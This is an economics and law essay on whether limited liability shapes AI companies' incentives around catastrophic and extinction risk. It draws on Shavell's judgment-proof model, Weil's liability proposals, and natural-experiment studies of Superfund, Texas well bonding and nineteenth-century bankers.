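# Limited liability and extinction-level AI risk

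## The claim that extinction makes limited liability irrelevant

Limited liability means that a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If the company fails with damages unpaid, its creditors can take what the company owns, but ordinarily not the shareholders' houses, savings or other businesses. Most large companies have limited liability, including those that build the most advanced AI systems.

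Some researchers think AI systems could cause disasters that no company could pay for, and some think they could kill everyone. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics of limited liability argue that it encourages companies to take such risks, because owners keep the gains and can escape most of the losses. One reply is that this argument fails for extinction, because no owner could escape that. This reply combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

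### A company worth 10 million dollars

Suppose a company is worth $10 million and runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage. If the accident happens and a court holds the company liable for all the damage, the company pays $10 million and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $90 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay the damages a court could award against it. The $90 million is an externality, a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it. Economists say the company externalizes this cost, and would internalize it if it had to pay.

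The gap affects decisions well before any accident. The expected damage is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, but the company expects to pay only 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Suppose a safety measure costing $400,000 would remove the risk entirely. The measure would be well worth the money for society, but it would cost the company four times what the company would save. Or suppose no such measure exists and the project would earn $500,000. The owners would still expect to gain by going ahead, although the expected damage is twice the profit.

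In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed formally that a party with too few assets may take too little care and may also engage in risky activities that it should have avoided. He gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Insurance could cover the shortfall, but the same shortage of assets weakens the motive to buy it. If the $10 million company insured itself for the full $100 million, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for damage that its owners would never have had to cover.

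Limited liability is only one source of this gap. Suppose a single person owns the company, and compare what the victims could collect with the rule and without it:

| Owner's other wealth | Victims collect under limited liability | Victims collect if the owner owes the company's debts |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| None | $10 million | $10 million |

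Limited liability explains the whole shortfall for the richest owner but none of it for an owner with no other assets, whose victims would be no better off if the rule were abolished. The judgment-proof problem can also arise without a company. Shavell (2005) modelled individuals instead of firms and found that those whose assets fall short of the potential harm engage in risky activity too often. Courts also sometimes make exceptions to limited liability by "piercing the corporate veil", or holding a shareholder liable for a wrong the company committed.

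### Why critics apply this to AI companies

Critics argue that limited liability worsens the race between AI companies because shareholders receive the full gains if their company wins, while their losses stop at the price of their shares. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* notes that no single AI company could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. In practice a company's liability stops at what it can pay, so it has no financial reason to take more precautions against losses beyond that point, and victims bear the rest. The first company to sell a much more capable system may also win customers, capital and political influence, so a company that moves computing power and staff from building capabilities to safety risks losing ground to rivals that do not. Friedman describes this as a prisoner's dilemma,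 a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, also finds that many harms from AI fall on third parties and that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may put themselves at a competitive disadvantage.

People disagree about how much of this to blame on the cap. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered which AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that he thinks commercial insurers could cover. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, and that many of the startups plausibly could not, though the leading startups have grown several times over since then. Trout works for an AI insurance company and had earlier treated judgment-proofness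 as the industry's main distortion, but he came to think that the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter at least as much. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times.

In these debates, "limited liability" often stands for the broader complaint that the people who profit from AI development would not pay for the worst things it could do. That complaint could still be valid even if the legal rule turned out to have little effect.

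### The objection

Critics tend to treat extinction as the most extreme case of a company causing more damage than it can pay for. *Foom Liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is typical. It gives human extinction as its example of an accident that causes more damage than any company could compensate for, and guesses that liability would supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive. In the small example, extinction is the case where the company is still worth $10 million and the damage is as large as possible.

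The objection is that extinction does not belong on this scale at all. Nobody seems to have defended the argument at length in print, so the following version is a reconstruction:

1. Limited liability matters because it lets owners escape part of a loss that their company causes.
2. In an extinction nobody escapes. Owners, founders and officials die along with their families, and their wealth becomes worthless.
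3. So neither companies nor states can externalize that loss.
4. So arguments from limited liability apply only to smaller catastrophes.

The first premise fits the $10 million company well, at least if the owner has other wealth. The accident then costs the owner only the shares, which is what the critics object to.

The second premise holds only if extinction means that everyone dies. A disaster that kills most people but spares those with money and remote property would leave some owners better placed than their victims. The premise also holds only if the owners are still alive when the disaster comes, since someone could grow rich from a dangerous system and die of old age before it does its damage.

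The third step also applies to states, but the argument for them is slightly different. A government has no shareholders and gains nothing from company law, but it can still externalize a risk, for example by permitting a project whose accidents would mostly harm people in other countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments may face a trade-off between advancing their domestic AI capabilities and adopting safety measures that slow them down, especially if other countries do not adopt comparable measures. According to the objection, all this is true of limited disasters, but extinction would also kill the government's own officials and citizens, so the harm could not be shifted onto foreigners.

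The conclusion allows that limited liability may encourage recklessness about bounded catastrophes, meaning those after which there are survivors and courts can still award and collect damages. Some proposals for tougher liability seem to address only such cases. *ULC and AI x risk*, another LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical "unlimited liability corporation" whose executives could lose everything they own, which goes beyond removing the shareholders' protection. In its scenario, an AI system kills a million, fifty million or a billion people, and angry survivors decide on the punishment. Because this threat depends on there being survivors, a defender of the objection could cite the post as an illustration of the fourth step.

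### Who holds something like this view

The nearest published statements of this claim come from writers who reject it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls it a "widely held intuition" that a large enough potential disaster will restrain a race, then builds a model in which it does not. Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) considers the idea that almost nobody would want to deploy systems known to threaten humanity's existence, and replies that most of the harm would fall on people other than the one deciding. People debating online often make the argument more personal, saying that the heads of AI companies have families and would die like everyone else, however rich they were, so they already have an excellent reason to be careful. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the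 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to explain why people nonetheless build things they fear may kill them. One of its explanations is that an engineer may expect the disaster whether or not he takes the job.

These statements all concern self-preservation, not company law, and together they amount to a stronger claim than the numbered argument. The fourth step of that argument is only that limited liability is not to blame for extinction risk, which could be true even if founders were reckless for another reason, such as overconfidence or fear of a rival. The stronger claim is that the prospect of dying will restrain founders. Evidence that company leaders take extinction risks would count heavily against this claim but leave the numbered argument more or less intact.

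Lawyers and the objectors can agree, for different reasons, that ordinary lawsuits cannot deal with extinction after the fact. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that nobody would be left to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes about AI liability, counts extinction among "practically non-compensable" harms, for which nobody could bring a suit or collect a judgment. He also includes disasters that leave survivors but no working courts. The objectors infer that the law has nothing to correct because those responsible die too, while Weil infers that the law has failed to charge for the largest harm of all. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he grants that whoever destroys the world also dies, but says people do not feel their own deaths as so great a loss as the deaths of eight billion others and the loss of all future civilization.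 He wants the law to make them take that larger loss into account.

### Two questions in one argument

Weil and the objectors disagree about the third step, where the argument runs two questions together:

- Would changing the liability rule change what companies and their owners do?
- Do the people who take the risk bear its full cost?

Limited liability can be irrelevant whether or not the responsible party bears the full cost of the harm. Suppose a company worth $10 million causes $100 million of damage, and its owner has no other wealth. Abolishing limited liability would not change what the owner pays, and the victims would still bear $90 million of the damage. If a company worth $200 million caused the same accident, abolishing limited liability would again make no difference, because the company could pay for all the damage. Showing that limited liability is irrelevant to extinction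 therefore does not establish which of these two cases extinction resembles.

The word "escape" obscures a gap in the argument. The second premise concerns the decision-makers' loss of their own lives, families and wealth, while the third step concerns the loss to everyone. Getting from one to the other requires a further premise, that a person who stands to lose everything will give the risk as much weight as the total loss deserves. Weil and Grace both deny this. The objection's best defence is probably that an owner who already faces death has nothing left for a court to threaten. But this bears only on the first question, because it gives a reason to doubt that a harsher rule would add any deterrence. It doesn't show whether the existing deterrence is proportionate to eight billion deaths.

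The first question also covers indirect effects, because a rule about survivable disasters could affect the risk of extinction. Trout expects measures against catastrophes short of extinction to reduce the chance of extinction too, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. If a company trained and tested its systems more carefully because its owners feared a $50 billion judgment, the same care might catch a fault that would have killed everyone. The fourth step depends on this spillover being absent or too small to matter.

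## Liability theory: what the rule changes as the harm grows

Shavell's 1986 model explains why a company that couldn't pay for a $100 million accident would take no more care to avoid a $100 billion one. With one addition, it also lets us separate the two questions conflated in the objection.

### Shavell's model

Shavell considers an "injurer", meaning a person or company that might cause an accident and can take care to prevent it. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar of care buys a smaller reduction in risk than the one before. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

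x + p(x) × h

At that level, the last dollar of care reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar.

The injurer faces a different sum. Even if a court holds it liable for all the harm, it can lose no more than its assets, y. An injurer that looks only at its own expected costs therefore minimizes:

x + p(x) × (the smaller of h and y)

When the harm is less than the injurer's assets, the two sums are identical and the injurer takes the right amount of care. Once the harm exceeds the assets, h disappears from the injurer's sum, so further increases in the harm don't change the injurer's behaviour. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He proves the same result for injurers who dislike risk.

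Take the $10 million company again, with its 1% chance of an accident. Suppose it can buy safety measures for $40,000 each, and each one halves the remaining risk. The first measure cuts the company's expected payment from $100,000 to $50,000, which is worth the price. The second would save only another $25,000, so the company stops at one. The table compares this with the number of measures worth buying for society, and with the number the company would buy if an owner with another $200 million owed its debts:

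| Harm from an accident | Measures worth buying for society | Bought under limited liability | Bought if the rich owner owes the debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $100 million | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| $1 billion | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| $10 billion | 11 | 1 | 5 |

Abolishing limited liability completely solves the problem for the $100 million accident. It helps with the larger accidents, but the owner stops at five measures because he can lose at most $210 million.

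These figures assume strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the harm is $100 million and a court would require all four measures. A company that buys them spends $160,000 and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. Shavell proved that this chance to escape liability leads injurers to take proper care at lower levels of assets. A company needs $64 million before it will buy the fourth measure under strict liability, but only $32 million under negligence. The negligence rule therefore helps when the harm is a few times larger than the company's assets, but does little when the harm is much larger, since a company would still need about $4 billion to take proper care over a $10 billion accident. A court would also have to know what proper care was, and Weil said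 in his AXRP interview that even the leading AI companies don't really know how to build safe systems.

Companies short of assets may take more care than this. Trout cites the economist T. Randolph Beard, who pointed out that victims can no longer collect money spent on safety, so a company facing bankruptcy is partly spending the victims' money. The effect is tiny for rare disasters. At a 0.5% risk of an accident, it lowers the real cost to the company of a $40,000 safety measure by about $200.

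Shavell's injurers survive their accidents. To bring in extinction, let w be the owner's wealth outside the company, and let v be the value the owner places on his own life and his family's. If he owns the whole company, he stands to lose:

- in a survivable accident under limited liability, the smaller of h and y;
- in a survivable accident without limited liability, the smaller of h and y + w;
- in extinction, y + w + v under either rule.

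Changing the liability rule does not alter the last line, so the objection is right about it. But that line also omits h, the harm to everyone else. An owner who cares only about himself and his family would therefore take the same precautions if the disaster killed them and nobody else.

### Six outcomes

When a disaster is too large for the company to pay for, abolishing limited liability makes available the smaller of two amounts: the unpaid harm and the owners' other wealth. Valaquenta (2026), in *Of Equitable Liability*, writes the unpaid harm as (H − A)⁺. H is the harm the law recognizes, A is what the company, its insurance and similar funds can pay, and the plus sign means that the amount is never less than zero. Valaquenta argues that limited liability gives shareholders free protection against this excess. The protection is worth something to them only if they have other wealth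 to protect and a court could otherwise take it. Few of the disasters that people fear from AI meet both conditions:

| Outcome | Who bears the loss | Can victims collect damages? | Would abolishing limited liability add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the company can pay | The owners, once the company has paid the victims | Yes, in full | No |
| Harm above the company's assets, with courts working | The owners up to the value of the company, the victims beyond that | In part | Yes, up to the owners' other wealth |
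| Collapse with survivors but no courts | Nearly everyone, though some owners may keep land and supplies | No | No, unless courts return |
| Permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems | Everyone, though some may go on living in comfort | Only if the systems in control allow it | Almost certainly not |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Everyone outside the group; the owners may be inside it | No | No, unless the attempt fails |
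| Extinction | Everyone | No | No |

So the rule has a direct effect only in the second outcome. The concession to the critics in the objection's fourth step was too broad, because it covered every outcome short of extinction and the rule has no direct effect in three of those. The second outcome still includes disasters as large as COVID-19, since American courts kept working through the pandemic and no AI company could have paid for the damage.

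The boundary between the first two outcomes is easier to move than the table suggests. A rich company can put a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets, and limited liability then protects the parent company as a shareholder. The subsidiary cannot pay for an accident that the group as a whole could easily afford. This is a reason to care about the rule even if the largest technology companies look solvent.

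Collapse is a matter of degree. If courts reopened after five years and could still trace who owned what, survivors could sue and the accident would belong in the second row. An owner who expected this might take some extra care if the law exposed his other wealth, but the chance that courts never reopened would lower his expected liability. Weil's category of practically non-compensable harm begins with accidents smaller than a collapse, since it also includes harms too expensive to insure. His example is an accident that kills a million people, after which courts would still be open but victims could not recover most of the damages.

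Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose control of their future to AI systems for good. Owners might keep their houses and even their shares, and the AI systems might let courts keep settling property disputes. But it is hard to see what damages a court could award humanity for losing the ability to govern itself. Valaquenta's H includes only harm that the law recognizes, so it may not include this loss.

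The objection applies least to a seizure of power. Trout mentions a warning from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, that a company with a decisive lead could turn its economic dominance into political control, or even a world dictatorship. Owners who belonged to the ruling group would gain from this, so the claim that nobody escapes would be false. But tougher liability would not help, because the group would control the courts. The law could punish a failed attempt, but the organizers would presumably fear prison more than damages.

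The table describes the position after a disaster, so it omits the rule's indirect effect on extinction risk through precautions taken beforehand. Suppose the $10 million company has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction as well as its 1% chance of a $100 million accident, and each $40,000 safety measure halves both risks. Its owner has another $200 million and values his family's lives, including his own, at $90 million. Under limited liability he buys one measure. If he is personally liable for the company's debts, he buys four, which reduces the chance of extinction to an eighth of its level under limited liability. His loss in an extinction is the same under either rule, so he buys the extra measures only because he is liable for more of the damage from the smaller accident.

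But if preventing extinction takes different work from preventing ordinary accidents, changing the rule would not reduce the risk of extinction, and could even do harm by drawing safety staff towards the problems most likely to end in court.

### Which companies could pay $20 billion?

For an accident of a given size, the first two rows of the table differ only in whether the company can pay. Trout based his $20 billion test on the limits of insurance, not on a forecast of the damage AI would do. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several.

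The US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, so $20 billion corresponds to about 1,400 deaths. Policy analysts derive this value per death, called the value of a statistical life, from what people pay to avoid small risks. Courts would probably award less per death because, as Weil notes, tort law does not count the value of a life to the person who lost it. Trout's test therefore corresponds to a very large industrial accident, far smaller than most of the catastrophes in this debate.

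Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed because each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and similar annual revenue. Most of the startups looked much weaker because they mainly owned algorithms, brands and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Their staff could also leave for rivals, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, whose investors might have provided the money or might have rushed to sell. He thought xAI was safer because it had valuable computing equipment and the backing of Elon Musk, whose wealth was then about $374 billion. But limited liability means Musk would not have had to pay, so his wealth would have helped the victims only if he had chosen to rescue the company.

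Several of these judgments are now out of date. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that the company has about $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could pay $20 billion from that, but it has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and in a bankruptcy its computing suppliers might compete with victims for whatever was left. xAI has merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which has far more assets to lose.

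OpenAI is still the hardest to judge. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, but in the autumn it cut the target for its next round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Pritchard reported in early December that OpenAI had extended the round (*OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, 2026). If OpenAI has trouble raising $20 billion to grow, it would probably find it harder to raise that much to compensate victims.

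Most of the leading companies could probably now survive a $20 billion judgment, so limited liability would make little difference to them in an accident of that size. It would matter more in a larger accident. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

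Trout also criticizes the basic judgment-proof model for looking only at a company's current financial assets. Bankruptcy could also cost owners the company's future profits. This matters most for fast-growing companies, whose share prices are based largely on expected profits. If an accident bankrupted a trillion-dollar startup, its owners might lose a trillion dollars, while victims could collect only a fraction of that. A company's market value is therefore a reasonable estimate of what its owners have at stake, but it tends to overstate what victims could recover.

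### How far unlimited liability would go

Under one proposal, a legislature would declare a company an "unlimited liability corporation" because of the harm it had done. Victims could then pursue the personal assets of its executives, and perhaps those of other employees and shareholders. The proposer does not want such a law passed now, but hopes executives will behave better if they can imagine one. Readers objected that the US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. The threat might still work on an executive who doubted that furious survivors would respect the Constitution.

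Even if the law were valid, executives' money would add little. Sam Altman's wealth was $3.1 billion in November 2026, according to Forbes figures in Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026). OpenAI was then worth about $1.25 trillion, although The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) notes that the company had confirmed only the $852 billion valuation from March. At $14.2 million per death, these sums would go as far as this:

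| Wealth at stake | Amount | Deaths covered |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's personal wealth | $3.1 billion | about 220 |
| Anthropic's money on hand | $131 billion | about 9,200 |
| Musk's personal wealth in 2025 | $374 billion | about 26,000 |
| OpenAI at its confirmed value | $852 billion | 60,000 |
| OpenAI at its reported value | $1.25 trillion | about 88,000 |

Musk's wealth would substantially increase what victims could collect, and so would the assets of large corporate shareholders. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank all invested in OpenAI's March round, and if they were liable for its debts, victims could collect trillions of dollars more. But each additional trillion covers only about 70,000 deaths, and a corporate shareholder can go bankrupt too. For a disaster that killed a billion people, damages would come to about $14 quadrillion, many times what everyone on Earth owns. In Shavell's model,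 unlimited liability raises the most that owners can lose, but once damages exceed that amount, owners pay nothing more for additional deaths.

The extra liability might also fall on the wrong people. Shavell argued that making others pay for an injurer's accidents reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Public shareholders often lack that control. At Anthropic, one share held by a company the founders own will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If the law made Anthropic's ordinary shareholders liable, investors could make it harder for the company to raise money by selling its shares or refusing to buy them, but they could not outvote the founders on safety.

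Punishments other than damages could increase the most an injurer stands to lose. Shavell suggested criminal penalties, notably prison, for people who would not take good care if only their assets were at stake. The threat of prison could deter an executive, rich or poor, from risking a disaster that left a working government, but it would add nothing to the loss he already faces in an extinction.

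### How much of the loss the decision-makers would bear

The objection's third step fails because the "everything" that the decision-makers would lose is a small part of the total harm. The deaths of 8.2 billion people, valued at $14.2 million each, come to about $116 quadrillion. If 1,000 people control an AI company worth $1.25 trillion, the company and their lives are together worth about $1.26 trillion, or roughly eleven millionths of the total. If each of them also counts ten relatives at full value, the share rises to twelve millionths.

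These numbers use the US value of a statistical life for everyone, but estimates of that value rise with income. A World Bank (2025) paper on road safety puts it at about $404,000 for a country with an average income of $5,726. Applying that figure to everyone else and the US figure to the decision-makers still gives them a share of only about 0.04%. Both calculations overstate their share, since they leave out everyone who would have been born later and treat the whole company as the decision-makers' property.

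The decision-makers might also value their own lives far more highly than these figures suggest, particularly when the danger is no longer small. But their own loss would equal the total only if each of the 1,000 valued his life at about $116 trillion. A person can regard his own death as the worst thing that could happen to him and still give the risk far too little weight, because his precautions would also protect billions of other people.

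A small share of the loss can still be a strong motive when the risk is high. By these figures, the decision-makers would pay up to about $12.6 billion to remove a 1% chance of extinction, which might fund a great deal of safety research. The problem is worse for small risks. Weil wants a company to wait, perhaps six months, for better safety techniques if it thinks a new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Removing that risk would be worth about $116 billion to humanity, but only about $1.3 million to the decision-makers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Delaying one model would cost a company only part of its revenue, but that could easily be more than $1.3 million and still far less than $116 billion.

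On these figures, decision-makers who don't care about other people leave almost all of the harm out of their calculation, however intensely they care about dying. This seems a better way to put Weil's remark that people feel their own deaths less than the loss of everyone else, which may sound odd because most people fear their own deaths more than a stranger's. Weil wants decision-makers to be as cautious as they would be if they "owned the world". Some may already be that cautious out of concern for others, but the objection was supposed to work without altruism.

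The third step also fails for states, although by a smaller margin. The officials who approve a project would bear as tiny a share of the loss as the executives who run it. A government might do better by taking its citizens' lives fully into account. The United States has about 340 million people, or 4% of the world's population. If its government gave full weight to every American life and none to any other, it would ignore 96% of the deaths, though it would still count several thousand times as much of the loss as the company's decision-makers do.

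## Natural experiments: how companies behaved when their liability changed

Shavell's model predicts that people take less care when the law protects more of their wealth, as long as an accident could cost more than the company can pay. Nobody can test this by randomly assigning liability rules to companies, but laws and court rulings sometimes change the liability of some owners and not others. Economists call these events natural experiments because they can compare the two groups, as in a drug trial. Three such studies concern toxic waste, abandoned oil wells and bad loans. All of these can cost more than a company owns, but unlike extinction, they leave courts in place to enforce liability. The studies are therefore evidence about whether changing the liability rule changes behaviour, but not about whether anyone pays the full cost of extinction.

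### Parent companies and toxic waste

The 1980 US law usually called Superfund makes the owners and operators of a polluted site pay to clean it up. If a subsidiary ran the site and cannot pay, the government may try to collect from the parent company. Federal courts used to disagree about when it could. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary's business, or merely had the power to. Others required the government to pierce the corporate veil, which is much harder. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent could still be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself, but not for ordinary supervision such as appointing directors and approving budgets.

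The ruling gave new protection to parent companies in some regions and changed little in the rest. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two sets of regions, using the toxic chemical reports that plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with about half the plants in each group. They estimated that the ruling raised ground pollution, the kind Superfund mainly deals with, by 5% to 9% over the next five years.

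Akey and Appel also checked whether the increase fit the theory. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, did not pollute more. The increase came from subsidiaries with weak credit scores, which were the most likely to leave a parent company to pay. Production did not rise noticeably, but plants made 15% to 17% fewer of the changes to equipment and processes that reduce waste.

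However, the pollution estimate is fragile. Each record covers one chemical at one plant in one year, and nearly 85% of the records show no release into the ground. Akey and Appel used logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, they first added one pound to every figure. This gives small releases a lot of influence on the estimate. If one plant goes from zero to 100 pounds while another goes from a million pounds to 500,000, total pollution falls by almost half, but the average logarithm rises.

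Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reproduced one of the original estimates exactly, then reanalysed the same data with Poisson regression, which can handle zeros. The 5% increase became a 5% decrease, with a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points in either direction, so the data don't show whether total ground pollution rose or fell. Cohn and colleagues re-ran only the simplest of Akey and Appel's models, and the more elaborate ones might hold up better. But the estimated effect also changed direction in two of the five other finance papers they checked, which suggests that the choice of method matters a lot with data like these.

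The finding about waste-reducing equipment looks more reliable than the headline number. It rests only on whether a plant made such a change, so the problem with logarithms does not arise. Before the ruling, plants in the affected regions were more likely to make these changes than plants elsewhere, as one would expect if liability had been making their parent companies careful. The gap narrowed after the ruling. Something else could have caused that, but the results for plants without parent companies make a general regional trend less plausible.

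### Small oil producers in Texas

When an oil or gas well runs dry, the owner is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak into groundwater and the air. This typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Around 2000, a fifth of Texas producers had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year. Such a producer could pump a well until it was worthless, go out of business and leave the state to plug it.

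A 2001 Texas law required every producer to post a bond, a guarantee from an insurer or similar backer to pay if the producer did not. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licences, starting in March 2002. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare producers who had to comply with similar ones who were not yet due to renew. He estimated that the requirement raised the share of producers leaving the industry at renewal by about five or six percentage points, from a base of about 10%.

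Almost all of the increase came from small firms. Boomhower's online appendix gives the share of producers that left in each year, running from March to February:

| Size of producer | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

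Producers outside the largest fifth also cut output by about 5% when they became bonded. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in the three years before or the three years after. Firms leaving the industry went from abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month in total to about three. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

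The evidence on who left the industry is stronger than the evidence on environmental damage. For abandoned wells and violations, Boomhower mainly compared the years before and after the rule, so other changes at the time could have contributed to the improvement. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that large drillers' violations of water-protection rules hardly changed. If the whole industry had been improving for unrelated reasons, those violations would probably have fallen too.

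A bond also differs from a change in limited liability. It increases the reachable assets, meaning everything a court could collect from a company, its insurers and, where the law allows, its owners, without exposing the shareholders' other wealth. The producer must also pay for the bond whether or not anything goes wrong, and the insurer sets the premium partly by the producer's safety record. Some small firms may have left because of the cost alone. The Texas study is therefore better evidence for the judgment-proof problem in general than for the critics' complaint about shareholders.

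More recent work suggests that companies also avoid environmental liabilities by selling the assets that carry them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed US wells as they changed owners. Owners were especially likely to sell low-revenue wells, and the buyers tended to be low-revenue companies. The wells that were sold went on producing similar amounts but were less likely to be plugged. Other explanations are possible, since small companies may run old wells more cheaply, and the wells that owners sell may differ from the ones they keep. But if Armitage and colleagues are right that firms use sales to avoid environmental liabilities, a bond requirement that covers only some companies would encourage those companies to sell their worst wells to exempt ones. A rich company that puts a dangerous project into a poor subsidiary is doing much the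 same thing without an outside buyer.

### Bankers and their wives' property

Both of these changes in liability applied to companies, but in nineteenth-century New England, marriage laws changed how much individual bankers stood to lose. Shareholders of national banks, including the bankers who ran them, could owe a further sum if the bank failed. Under the older marriage laws, much of a bride's property passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. States then passed laws that kept a wife's property separate, so bankers who married after these laws took effect had less household property at risk.

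*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks between 1867 and 1880 whose managers had married before these laws with those whose managers had married after. Banks run by the better-protected managers borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. During the depression of 1873 to 1878, they lost more capital and more of their depositors' money.

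Of the three studies, this one comes closest to the case of a rich founder. The law reduced how much of a decision-maker's private wealth creditors could reach, which is w in the previous section's model, without affecting his bank's assets. The study's main weakness is that wedding dates were not random. Bankers who married after a law passed were probably younger on average, and young bankers might take more risks under any law. Still, Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, presumably those with the richest wives, and age alone would not easily explain that.

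A common defence of limited liability is that without it, frightened owners would turn down good risks along with bad ones. Koudijs and colleagues looked for signs of this by checking which of about 1,000 manufacturers in 1870 had adopted steam power, then an expensive new technology. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more banking capital, but it made no difference whether the bank presidents there had married before or after the law that protected some of them. By this measure, the protected bankers' greater recklessness does not seem to have sped up the region's progress. The other two studies are roughly consistent with this, since production did not noticeably rise when parent companies gained protection, and in Texas most production moved to other companies when small producers lost theirs.

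### From bankruptcy to extinction

The evidence from Texas and New England seems fairly good, and the Superfund evidence is weaker but points the same way. In each case the response was concentrated where Shavell's model predicts, among subsidiaries with poor credit, the smallest drillers, and the bankers with the most newly protected wealth. So liability rules probably do change how much risk people take when the harm can exceed a company's assets and courts can collect. Chemical companies changed their equipment purchases after a ruling about parent companies, which suggests that at least some executives pay attention to such rules.

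People who raise the objection about extinction already accept this, however. Their objection concerns cases where the decision-makers would die too, and none of these decision-makers was taking a comparable risk with his own life. A banker who made a bad loan might lose his house. If the loan had also carried some chance of killing him and his family, he would have had a reason to refuse it under either marriage law. We can't tell from the New England data whether he would have refused it regardless of the law, or whether protecting his wife's property might still have led him to take the risk.

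The studies also provide weak evidence against the possible spillover from ordinary accidents to extinction risk. After the Bestfoods ruling weakened liability for ground pollution, Akey and Appel looked for changes in air and water pollution, which Superfund mostly did not cover, and found no clear change in either. If owners adjust only the precautions that affect their legal bills, the threat of lawsuits over ordinary AI accidents may do little about dangers that would never reach a court. The evidence is weak because the estimates were imprecise and AI safety work may overlap more than pollution controls do.

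The effects in all three studies also depended on somebody being able to collect. Collecting was hard even with the courts open. The government brought Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura, but all three companies filed for bankruptcy and it recovered only a fraction. Texas got around part of the problem by making producers arrange the money beforehand. But insurers charge for a risk because they expect to pay claims, so they would have no reason to charge for a disaster that left nobody to file one.

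The harms were also small compared with those people fear from AI. An average Superfund cleanup costs $43 million, equivalent to about three deaths at $14.2 million each. Even the claim against Lyondell is equivalent to fewer than 350 deaths. Insurers could judge a Texas driller by its past violations, but no AI company has a record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of another. A small driller also had no prospect of dominating the world economy by beating its rivals. A company with that prospect might respond less to a change in liability than these companies did.

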